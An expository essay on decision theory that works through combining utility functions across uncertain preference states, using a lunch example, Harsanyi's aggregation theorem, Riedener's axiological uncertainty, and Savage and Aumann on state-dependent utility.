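# Combining Utility Functions When You Do Not Know Which Preferences Will Apply

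## Utility functions and the problem of not knowing which preferences apply

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers more. Decision theory, the study of how people should choose given their beliefs and preferences, uses these functions to deal with risk. When an option could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by that outcome's probability. On the standard theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

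This procedure assumes that the person has a single utility function. Often she has several, and which one applies depends on something she does not yet know. A woman who likes bagels when she is well may want soup when her mouth is sore, and she may have to order lunch before she knows how her mouth will feel. A preference state is a condition that determines which preferences apply, and a conditional utility function is the utility function that holds in that state. Even if she knows how probable each preference state is and exactly what she would want in each, she does not have enough information to work out what to order, because of how people get utility numbers.

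### Lotteries and the four axioms

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She would most like to be dry with her hands free, then dry and carrying an umbrella, then wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella is better, with an expected utility of 5 against 4 for leaving it at home. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it is better, with 4.4 against 4. Because the better choice changes while the ranking stays the same, utilities must also record how far apart the outcomes are, which requires a way to measure those distances.

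In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure utilities. A lottery is any option that yields given outcomes with given probabilities, so a sure thing counts as a lottery with one prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with someone who likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, which is also the lottery's expected utility.

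The method works only if her preferences hang together in the right way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
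- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when both are diluted in the same way. A lottery that gives B with probability *p* and C otherwise is at least as good to her as one that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, whatever C may be.

If her preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of *u*. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function meets all four conditions.

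Each of these axioms has critics. Continuity implies that a person would risk her life for ten dollars if the chance of dying were small enough. Many people deny that they would, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence conflicts with a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. When one of a hundred tickets is drawn at random, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options pay nothing instead, many of the same people switch to the gamble, although only a part common to both options has changed. No utility function fits both choices. These are serious doubts about expected utility as a whole, but the lunch problem is separate, because it arises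 even for someone who satisfies all four axioms in each preference state.

### What the numbers mean

The holiday scale began with two free choices, 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff. Someone else might have started with 1 and 5, and then Bangkok would have had to get 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation; converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example. Such a transformation never alters a choice. If *v* = *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, then the expected value of *v* is *a* times the expected value of *u*, plus *b*, because the probabilities sum to one. The lotteries therefore stay in the same order. The theorem also implies that two utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries can differ only by a positive affine transformation.

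The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both holiday scales (3/4 against 1/4 on the first, 3 against 1 on the second). The other quantities change between the scales. Cardiff's number goes from 1 to 5, the ratio of Cardiff's number to Bangkok's drops from 4/3 to 5/4, and the difference between the two cities grows from 1/4 to 1. Subtracting one utility from another removes the constant *b*, and dividing one difference by another removes the multiplier *a*, so of these quantities only the ratio of utility differences reflects anything about the person.

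*Pinpointing Utility*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, builds its whole account of utility on such ratios. It takes a normal day as its reference point and the improvement a tasty sandwich would bring as its unit, then supposes that a day spent as a whale is 500 sandwiches better than a normal day. This means that the person is indifferent between one sandwich for certain and a 1/500 chance of the whale-day, whether or not she would ever want 500 sandwiches. The number can then be used to compare other gambles. If she is also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun in place of the usual rain, a certain sunny day must be as good to her as a 1/150 chance of being a whale.

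Each of these ratios compares utilities within one set of preferences. *Pinpointing Utility* calls comparing utilities between agents a "type error", the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong sort of data. In the holiday example, two people may rank the three cities alike and both be indifferent at a chance of 3/4, yet Cardiff may be a dream come true for one and merely the least bad trip for the other. They could agree about every possible lottery and still differ in this way, because each person's lotteries compare the distances between her own utilities only with one another.

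### Lunch with a mouth that may be sore

The same gap can exist within one person. Suppose the woman has a 0.3 chance of having a sore mouth. When she is well, she prefers the bagel, so we assign 1 to the bagel and 0 to soup. When she is sore, she prefers soup, so the values are reversed. The obvious next step is to average the values, weighted by probability, which gives soup 0.3 and the bagel 0.7, so she orders the bagel.

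But the choice of 1 and 0 in each state was arbitrary, as it was for Amsterdam and Cardiff. Any positive affine transformation of the sore-mouth function describes her sore-mouth preferences equally well. The table shows three versions of the sore-mouth function, with the function for being well unchanged.

| Utilities when sore | Average for soup | Average for bagel | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
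| soup 1, bagel 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | bagel |
| soup 10, bagel 0 | 3.0 | 0.7 | soup |
| soup 6, bagel 5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | bagel |

Multiplying the sore-mouth numbers by ten changes what she orders, even though her preferences when she is sore stay the same. Her order switches when the multiplier passes 7/3, the point where 0.3 times the multiplier equals 0.7. Adding five, as in the last row, doesn't change her order, because both averages rise by 1.5 and the gap between them stays at 0.4. This assumes that what she orders doesn't affect whether her mouth is sore. The problem therefore comes from the unit in which each function is written.

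If we run both functions from 0 to 1, we assume that getting soup rather than a bagel when she is sore matters exactly as much to her as getting a bagel rather than soup when she is well. That is a strong assumption, even though the scaling may look neutral. She would disagree with it if eating a bagel with a sore mouth meant an hour of pain, while on an ordinary day a bagel was only somewhat nicer than soup. Someone might still defend equal ranges as a rule, but they would need to give an argument for it.

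Asking her more questions about each state separately does not help either. Suppose yoghurt is added to the menu. When her mouth is sore, she finds it as good as an 80% chance of soup and a 20% chance of the bagel. When she is well, she finds it as good as a 30% chance of the bagel and a 70% chance of soup. Yoghurt then gets 0.8 in the sore-mouth function and 0.3 in the other. With the functions as first written, yoghurt averages 0.45 and the bagel still has the highest average. If the sore-mouth numbers are tripled, yoghurt has the highest average, and if they are multiplied by ten, soup does. Her answers precisely fix the distances between options within each state, but they do not determine how large one state's distances are relative to the other's.

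Utility functions are commensurable when their differences are expressed in a common unit, and hers are not. She lacks a combined utility function, a single function over both preference states and outcomes, which would assign numbers in the same unit to "sore, with soup" and "well, with a bagel".

The lunch example comes from *Utility Quilting*, which a now-anonymous author posted on LessWrong on 7 April 2013. *Utility Quilting* starts with a single function over meals and soreness together, then cuts it into a separate "patch" for each condition of the teeth, using whatever numbers are convenient in each patch. When it tries to compute the expected utility of soup at a 30% chance of soreness, the line ends in question marks. Combining the patches into a quilt requires a multiplier and a constant for each, chosen to put them all on one scale. The image is helpful, but it assumes that the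 patches fit together because they were cut from one function. Someone who has only ever had the patches has no original function in which to look up the multipliers, so she has to supply them herself.

### Four kinds of case

*Utility Quilting* uses a sore mouth as a warm-up for doubt about morality because it is about the simplest example there is. Two other kinds of case, both common, fall between these in difficulty. In all four, the chooser has a list of possible utility functions with a probability for each, and she must act before she learns which is right. Rescaling one function can reverse her choice. The cases differ in what would resolve the doubt and, more importantly, in whether anyone can compare the functions.

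When the only unknown is a bodily condition that will soon show itself, such as a sore mouth, the chooser is not really in doubt about her preferences. She knows what she likes when sore and what she likes when well, and she will find out which state she is in with the first bite. She has probably been in both states before, so she can use her memories to judge whether a bagel on a bad day is worse than soup on a good one.

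A taste that is unknown until tried is harder on both counts. The physicist Richard Feynman once turned a visit to a Thai restaurant into a mathematical problem about how adventurous to be with new dishes, and Scientific American's *How math can help you decide what to order for dinner* describes an experiment with 2,520 participants that supports his answer. By ordering a new dish, a diner learns whether she likes it, which she can't find out any other way and can use on every later visit. She may also never have been someone who loves the dish, so she can rely less on memory. If she cares only about enjoyment, however, she can avoid the problem by listing "a meal I enjoy" and "a meal I dislike" as two outcomes and ranking both within one utility function. Then she has ordinary uncertainty about what she will get, and both outcomes are already measured in a common unit.

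Another person's tastes raise a different difficulty. A host cooking for a guest may not know whether he loves or hates olives. A commenter on *Utility Quilting* proposed this model, in which one agent aims only to do what a second agent wants but does not fully know what that is, and the author agreed that it was more or less right. Both candidate utility functions belong to the guest, so this is not quite the problem of comparing two people. Still, the host cannot remember being him, and asking him may not be enough. He can tell her whether he likes olives, but if he has loved them all his life, he may have no view on how much worse the evening would be for a version of himself who hated them.

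Experience cannot settle which moral view is right. Someone who is unsure whether eating meat is a grave wrong or no wrong at all can eat a hamburger and still not know. Arguments may shift her probabilities, perhaps without end. *Utility Quilting* treats each moral view as a utility function over the same outcomes, but acknowledges that nobody has yet specified the outcomes, the views or the starting probabilities. Some views cannot be represented this way. If a view holds that no benefit, however large, could justify even a tiny risk of breaking a certain prohibition, it violates continuity and has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. When a view does have a utility function, its unit is less clear than in the other cases, because nobody remembers living under the truth of one view and then under the truth of another.

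It is debatable whether moral uncertainty belongs in the same calculation as uncertainty about sore teeth. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020), an article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, argues that a rational person can be uncertain of her own preferences, and that this uncertainty should play the same role in her decisions as uncertainty about facts in the world. *Utility Quilting* reaches a similar position by redescribing the uncertainty: "I know what my utility function is", but how good the outcomes are depends on moral facts still to be discovered. The question hardly arises for the woman at lunch, because anyone would count soreness as a fact about the world. It matters a good deal for moral doubt, because a person who rejects the parallel between moral and factual uncertainty has no reason to multiply by probabilities at all, whatever units she uses.

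## Why the combined function is a weighted sum

Suppose the woman at lunch treats her uncertainty about her mouth like any other uncertainty about facts. Two assumptions then determine almost everything about her combined utility function. Only one number they leave open affects what she should order.

### From two assumptions to a formula

The combined function applies to extended outcomes, which are pairs of a preference state *m* and an ordinary outcome *o*, such as "sore, with soup". Let u_m be the conditional utility function that holds in state *m*. The first assumption is that she has preferences over lotteries whose prizes are extended outcomes, and that these preferences satisfy the four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then guarantees a function U(m, o) whose expected value ranks these lotteries. This assumption does not yet connect U to her tastes, so U could rank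 soup below the bagel in both states.

The second assumption, agreement, rules this out. Whenever she is certain which preference state holds, her combined preferences match her preferences in that state. If she is sure that her mouth is sore, for example, she ranks every lottery over lunches as her sore-mouth function does. U(sore, o) and u_sore(o) are then two utility functions for the same preferences over the same lotteries, so they can differ only by a positive affine transformation. The same reasoning applies to every other state, which gives

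U(m, o) = k_m u_m(o) + c_m, with every k_m greater than zero.

The number k_m is the scale for state *m*, and c_m is its zero point. Agreement has to cover lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Cubing the numbers in the sore-mouth function would keep soup, yoghurt and the bagel in the same order, but yoghurt would drop from 0.8 to about 0.51, and the function would no longer match her choices between lotteries.

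To evaluate an order, she multiplies its expected utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results. If ū_m(A) is the expected value of u_m when she orders A and state *m* holds, the expected utility of A is the sum over all states of P(m)[k_m ū_m(A) + c_m]. Each conditional utility function u_m therefore has a weight of P(m)k_m, the probability of state *m* multiplied by the function's scale.

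### How many numbers are still open

With *n* preference states, the formula contains *n* scales and *n* zero points. The zero points cancel if her order does not affect the probabilities of the states, because Σ P(m)c_m is then the same for any two orders A and B:

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ P(m) k_m [ū_m(A) − ū_m(B)].

They would not cancel if scalding soup could make her mouth sore. She can also choose one of the scales freely, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change any comparison. She can set the scale for being well at 1, which leaves *n* − 1 scales that matter.

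For lunch, that means one multiplier, k_sore, which must exceed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, for soup to be the better choice. This threshold is the odds that she will be well. If the chance of soreness fell to 0.1, the threshold would rise to 9.

A third state adds a second scale. Suppose she might also be queasy, in which case she would want toast, and that the chances of being well, sore and queasy are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If her favourite dish in each state gets 1 and the others get 0, the bagel averages 0.6, soup 0.3 times k_sore, and toast 0.1 times k_queasy. With k_sore at 2.5, soup averages 0.75, and toast beats it only if k_queasy is above 7.5. (If she were queasy enough to be indifferent between all lunches, the scale for that state would make no difference.)

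The same arithmetic can apply to moral doubt. Someone choosing between a burger and a salad thinks there is a 0.7 chance that eating meat is fine and a 0.3 chance that it is wrong. If it is fine, she prefers the burger. We can set the scale for that view at 1 and call the scale for the other view *k*.

| | Burger | Salad | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is fine | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Eating meat is wrong | 0 | *k* | 0.3 |
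| Expected utility | 0.7 | 0.3*k* | |

Let *k* be the ratio of how much worse the burger is if eating meat is wrong to how much worse the salad is if eating meat is fine. The salad is better when *k* is greater than 2.33. Someone who thinks eating meat is a grave wrong if it is wrong at all will set *k* far above 2.33, so she should order the salad even though she thinks eating meat is probably fine. If she would be indifferent between the two meals at a 0.1 chance that eating meat is wrong, her *k* is 9. A general rule could instead set *k* from the numbers in the two utility functions, but if the result conflicted with her considered judgement, she would have a reason to reject the rule.

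### Harsanyi's theorem

A weighted sum also follows from a result about societies. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi asked how to rank options for a society whose members disagree. His aggregation theorem assumes that each member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that society's ranking satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Society's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

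The indifference condition allows negative weights. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that a stronger form of unanimity makes the weights positive. It requires society to prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and nobody has the opposite preference. Economists call the two conditions together the Pareto principle.

The conditions lead to addition even though none of them mentions it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show why with an example in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0. An apple is worth *a* to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* to Bob. The social scale runs from 0, where both get coconuts, to 1, where both get bananas. We want to find *x*, the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a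 strawberry.

In one coin toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In a second toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple and a half chance of a coconut in either toss, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, and by unanimity the two tosses are equally good. The expected value of the first toss is *x*/2. The second is worth half the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". So *x* is the sum of those two values.

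The last step is to find the two values. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has a stake, so the social ranking follows hers. "Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is worth *a* times *w*, where *w* is the social value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Similarly, Bob's strawberry contributes *s* times *v*, where *v* is the social value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. This gives *x* = *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum.

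*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a shorter proof that does not require each person to receive a separate fruit. It treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If society's list were not a weighted sum of the members' lists plus a constant, we could shift a little probability between outcomes so that society's expected utility changed but no member's did. Every member would be indifferent to the shift but society would not, which violates unanimity.

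To apply the theorem to lunch, we replace people with preference states. Unanimity now means that two orders are equally good overall if they are equally good both when she is well and when she is sore. It also means that an order is better overall if it is better in one state and no worse in the other. Her ranking of orders must then follow a weighted sum of the two conditional utility functions.

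Comparing this sum with the formula from the agreement assumption shows that the weight on each conditional utility function is P(m)k_m, up to a common multiplier. Harsanyi's theorem does not split this product into a probability and a scale. For example, if the probabilities of being well and sore are 0.7 and 0.3 and the scales are 1 and 2.5, the weights are 0.7 and 0.75. Probabilities of 0.5 each, with scales of 1.4 and 1.5, give the same weights and so the same lunch. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, connects a criticism of Harsanyi by the economist Prasanta Pattanaik to a version of this problem, the difficulty of scaling state-dependent utility when working out someone's subjective probabilities.

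The theorem does not choose the weights either. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary, we can build the weights into the functions and write a plain sum. Equal weights in the formula therefore do not show that the functions count equally. Two women with the same tastes in each state and the same chance of soreness could satisfy every condition and still order different lunches, because their utility scales differ.

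An earlier argument of Harsanyi's, from 1953, is even closer to the derivation from agreement. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being each member of society. In his later version, as Mongin and Pivato describe it, the observer ranks lotteries over pairs of a social state and a person's preferences, which are essentially extended outcomes. A "principle of acceptance" requires the observer to rank social states as a given person does when they are paired with that person's preferences. This is the agreement assumption again. The result is an equally weighted average of everyone's utilities, but the argument does not determine their scales, because anyone's utility function can still be multiplied by a positive number.

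### Riedener's version for uncertainty about value

The philosopher Stefan Riedener adapted these ideas to people who are unsure which things are good. He uses the word "axiology" for a theory of which options are better than which. In Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, there are two kinds of option. Some specify only what would happen if each axiology were true, and leave the axiologies' probabilities as they are. Others come with stipulated probabilities for the axiologies. The theorem has four main conditions:

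- Each axiology satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and prefers some options to others.
- The overall rankings, which take the uncertainty into account, satisfy the same axioms for both kinds of option.
- Pareto: take two options with the same stipulated probabilities. If they are equally good on every axiology that has some probability, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on all of these axiologies and better on some, it is better overall.
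- Consistency: if two options differ only in what they yield under one axiology, the two overall rankings agree about which is better.

When these conditions hold, one option is better than another in light of the uncertainty exactly when it has the higher expected moral value. The stipulated probabilities also let Riedener identify probabilities and scales separately, which Harsanyi's theorem does not allow. But they require the overall rankings to cover some very strange options. Riedener imagines a button, built by a demon, that makes an animal suffer only if one particular axiology is true. Nobody will ever face that choice, but he argues that the story is coherent and that such options can still be better or worse than others.

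The theorem also counts against "My Favourite Theory", a popular rule on which people should follow whichever theory they think most probable. At lunch, she would order as if she were well, however much pain the bagel might cause. The rule also violates the Pareto condition, since it treats two dishes as equal if she likes them equally when well, even when one would be much better for a sore mouth. Letting the less probable state break ties would repair this, but Riedener shows that the repaired rule violates Continuity.

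His example can be restated with food. Suppose she has a 2/3 chance of being well. When well, she likes a soft roll and a bagel equally, and both more than broth. When sore, she likes the roll best, and the bagel and broth equally. The rule breaks ties by her sore-mouth preferences, so the roll beats the bagel and the bagel beats broth. Continuity requires some lottery between the roll and broth to be exactly as good as the bagel. But any chance of broth makes the lottery worse than the bagel when she is well, so the rule ranks it below the bagel. With no chance of broth, she gets the roll, which is better than the bagel. No lottery between the roll and broth is therefore exactly as good as the bagel, so the rule violates Continuity.

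Riedener's account of the scales is less helpful to someone who does not yet know what to choose, because he defines comparisons of value between axiologies by utility differences in the function that represents the overall ranking. Someone who already has this ranking can derive the scales from it, but someone who needs the scales to construct the ranking has to get them elsewhere. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) argues against maximizing expected moral value by giving a counterexample, and suggests that the thesis fails because comparisons of moral value between theories are not meaningful. Riedener's conditions and definition together give these comparisons a meaning, so anyone who thinks they are meaningless has to reject the definition or one of the conditions.

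### Testing the assumptions

Agreement is hard to give up. Suppose she is certain to be sore, and her sore-mouth function gives one dish a utility of 20 and gives a gamble an equal chance of 10 or 31. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 20.5. If she took the square root of each utility before averaging, to be extra cautious, the dish would score higher, at about 4.47 to the gamble's 4.37. But her utilities were measured using lotteries, so they already reflect how she feels about risk. The extra caution would make her choose the dish even though she is certain that the gamble is better by her own preferences.

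Completeness is much more demanding. She must be able to compare any two lotteries over extended outcomes, including "sore, with soup" and "well, with a bagel". Mongin and Pivato raise this difficulty for Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has to imagine having other people's preferences. An observer called Alice may be able to take on some features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of them. A woman who has often had a sore mouth faces an easier task than Alice, though a person comparing two moral views probably faces a harder one. The proof does not need every comparison, since later work on the impartial observer gets the same result from a smaller set of lotteries.

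If some comparisons are missing, a range of scales may be acceptable. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, whose work Mongin and Pivato cite, extended Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences by using sets of utility functions. A range can still be enough to settle the choice. If every value of k_sore from 3 to 5 is acceptable to her, soup wins at all of them. But a range from 2 to 5 includes the threshold of 2.33, so the formula does not settle the choice.

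Besides Allais's example, Independence faces an objection about fairness between people. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, considers a benefit that can go to only one of two people, A or B. We can toss a coin for it or give it to A.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for it | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| Give it to A | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |

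With equal weights, the total is 1 in every cell, so giving the benefit to A for certain and tossing a coin for it have the same expected value. Independence implies the same: if it is equally good for A or B to have the benefit, a half chance of each is as good as giving it to A for certain. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake", and concluded that society's preferences should not have to follow expected utility theory.

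Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people choosing for society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already decided who would be A and who would be B, so there was no further reason to prefer the toss. Mongin and Pivato respond by citing Grant and colleagues, who argue that lotteries over who one is and lotteries over what happens need not obey the same axioms. If they are right, the chance B once had of being A may not make up for having no chance now.

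The objection is much weaker when there is only one person. Suppose the woman is equally likely to be well or sore, and the right lunch is worth 1 in either state and the wrong one 0. She could order soup, or toss a coin between soup and a bagel. The toss gives each set of preferences a chance of being satisfied, but her own chance of getting the right lunch is a half either way, and no second person loses out if she simply orders one or the other. People might still feel that a moral view they take seriously should have some chance of guiding what they do, but they would have to explain why a view can be owed fairness as a person can. Allais's challenge to Independence does apply to individuals, so it is as strong here as anywhere.

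Unanimity can similarly conflict with equality. In one of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a lottery gives one person 9 and another 81, with equal chances of who gets which. A second lottery gives them 25 and 64, again with equal chances. Each person expects 45 from the first lottery and 44.5 from the second, so the first is better by unanimity. But the first is certain to leave a wider gap between them, and someone who cares enough about equality will prefer the second. The lunch case has no such gap, because the woman will be either well or sore, and only one of the two numbers will apply to her meal.

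Hänni doubts unanimity for a different reason. Some wholes may have preferences that none of their parts have, and Hänni thinks this is likely when we divide a human mind into parts. For preference states, this doubt often has a simple answer. If the woman hates wasting food whether she is well or sore, that preference belongs in both conditional utility functions, and unanimity will preserve it. A wish about the uncertainty itself, such as wanting to order the same thing every day until she knows more, is harder to fit in, and she would have to include it in the description of the outcomes.

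Sen's main objection to Harsanyi was that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent preferences between lotteries, and nothing in the axioms makes them a measure of welfare or of how strongly someone feels. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add up the welfare of a society. It matters less to the woman at lunch, who only needs to choose between risky options, but it does affect how she sets her scale. If she judges that the pain of a bagel on a bad day is three times as intense as the disappointment of soup on a good one, she cannot set k_sore at 3 unless she also decides that she would trade risks of the two at that rate.

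A last difficulty for unanimity arises when people have different beliefs. In another example from Mongin and Pivato, A gives one state of the world a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4. A proposal would bring A 20 in that state and −10 otherwise, and B the reverse. Both expect to gain 8, so both prefer it to getting nothing, but only because each thinks the state that favors them is more likely. This "spurious unanimity" gives society little reason to accept the proposal. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem because everyone ranks the same lotteries. Mongin and Pivato (2019) observe in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* that this amounts to giving everyone identical probabilities, which is an extreme assumption for a society. The woman may also use different probabilities in different preference states, for instance if soreness makes hot soup more likely to hurt. But these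 probabilities are parts of one set of beliefs, so when an order is better in both states, that doesn't depend on any disagreement about the facts.

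## Why choices alone do not separate probability from importance

Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor a person's choices separate the weight P(m)k_m on a conditional utility function into its two factors, the probability P(m) and the scale k_m. If we knew which lunch order the woman would choose from every possible pair, we could work out the ratio of the weights on her two utility functions. But if the sore-mouth function had a large weight, we could not tell whether she thinks soreness is likely or thinks lunch matters more when she is sore.

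Economists know this problem from state-dependent utility, which depends on the state of the world as well as on what a person receives. Money is the usual example, since an extra $1,000 may be worth less to someone too ill to spend it. In these models, as O'Callaghan points out in *Context and Decision*, each state has its own scale and origin, just as each preference state does in the lunch example.

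Many economists use such models without difficulty. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026), for instance, separates risks that are independent of the state that changes a person's utility from risks that depend on that state. An illness creates the second kind of risk when it brings a bill and also changes how much money is worth to the patient. Such models become a problem when someone tries to infer a person's beliefs from her choices.

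### How Savage inferred beliefs from bets

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard account of such inferences in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. In his theory, a person chooses between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state of the world. Ordering soup is an act whose consequence is soup whether or not her mouth is sore. Savage proved that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy his postulates, she ranks the acts by expected utility, with one utility function for consequences and one set of probabilities for events. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had started from lotteries with given probabilities, but Savage inferred the probabilities from preferences between bets. Someone who prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if it is sunny presumably thinks rain is more likely.

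Someone might prefer to bet on rain because money is worth more to her when it rains, even if she doesn't think rain is more likely. Savage's postulates P3 and P4 require her tastes to be the same in every state.

- P3: If she prefers getting *x* for certain to getting *y* for certain, she also prefers *x* to *y* as what she gets if a particular event happens, whatever she would get otherwise. The exception is a "null" event, one in which she does not care what she gets.
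- P4: Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on a coin landing heads when the prize is $100, she still does when the prize is $9.

P3 ensures that if she prefers one prize to another in one state, she prefers it in every state. P4 ensures that her bets rank events by likelihood in the same way, whatever the prize.

The woman at lunch violates P3. Whichever dish she would choose if she had to have the same one in both states, she prefers the other dish in one of them, so Savage's theorem does not apply to her if the consequences are just "soup" and "bagel". Even when someone satisfies both postulates, inferring her beliefs from her bets can give the wrong answer.

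### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971, which Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 book of essays. Aumann's example is a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. If she dies, money will mean less to him, so he may prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks she is just as likely to die.

Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four ways the husband might react to his wife's death. In each, $*x* has a utility of *x* to him if she lives.

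| His reaction if she dies | Utility of $*x* if she dies | Effect on Savage's method |
|---|---|---|
| He becomes more cautious | √*x* | P4 fails |
| He renounces worldly goods | −*x* | P3 fails |
| Nothing matters to him any more | a constant | her death appears to have probability 0 |
| He enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | her death appears less likely than it is to him |

Caution can lead him to violate P4. Suppose he thinks survival and death are equally likely. He can bet either that she will live and a red ball will be drawn, or that she will die. The chance of red is 1/5, so the first bet has a 0.1 probability of winning and the second 0.5. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the second 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he chooses the first. With a prize of $9, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he chooses the second. His beliefs have not changed, but his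 bets rank the same events differently. Baccelli points out that this is not irrational, since P4 requires a person's attitude to risk to be the same whatever happens, and rationality does not.

The husband who renounces worldly goods reverses his preferences between prizes, as the woman at lunch does. In both cases, an observer with enough data could at least find out that Savage's method does not apply. The other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates. If the husband who enjoys everything half as much thinks survival and death equally likely, a $100 bet on her survival is worth 50 to him and a $100 bet on her death is worth 25. Savage's method therefore assigns survival a probability of 2/3, although the husband believes it is 1/2. P3 and P4 guarantee that he prefers more money to less in both states and that his attitude to risk stays the same, but not that a dollar is worth the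 same to him in both states.

Savage replied by describing the consequences more fully. On his view, the husband receives either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and these can have different utilities. They are extended outcomes, so the suggestion fits the combined utility function well. But it is a poor fit for Savage's own theorem, because his method needs acts that have the same consequence in every state, and one of these would give the husband "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation failed. Baccelli also objects that the reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition, since any difference the state makes becomes a difference between consequences. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, quotes Savage's admission that the problem was "serious", though he was prepared to accept it because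 he had no better solution.

### Different probabilities, same choices

The husband's case is an instance of a general result. Let P(m) and k_m be the woman's actual probabilities and scales. Choose any other set of probabilities Q(m), provided that none of them is zero, and define new scales

h_m = P(m)k_m / Q(m).

Then Q(m)h_m = P(m)k_m in every state. Every order has the same expected utility as before, so every choice is the same.

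Suppose, for example, that her chance of soreness is 0.3 and her scale for being sore is 3, with the scale for being well set at 1. The weights on the two functions are 0.7 and 0.9. They add up to 1.6, and dividing by this total gives 0.4375 and 0.5625. We can read these numbers as the probabilities of someone who thinks soreness more likely than not and whose scale is 1 in both states. If yoghurt is on the menu, with its utilities of 0.3 when she is well and 0.8 when she is sore, the two descriptions give these results:

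| | 0.3 chance of soreness, scale 3 | 0.5625 chance of soreness, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoghurt | 0.93 | 0.581 |
| Soup | 0.90 | 0.563 |
| Bagel | 0.70 | 0.438 |

Each number on the right is the number on the left divided by 1.6, so the order of the dishes is the same, as is the order of any lotteries between them. A 0.1 chance of soreness with a scale of about 11.6 fits her choices equally well, as does a 0.9 chance with a scale of about 0.14.

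More data of the same kind would not help. With *n* states, there are *n* − 1 independent probabilities and *n* − 1 scales that matter, but her choices determine only the *n* − 1 ratios between the weights, so half of the unknowns are always left undetermined.

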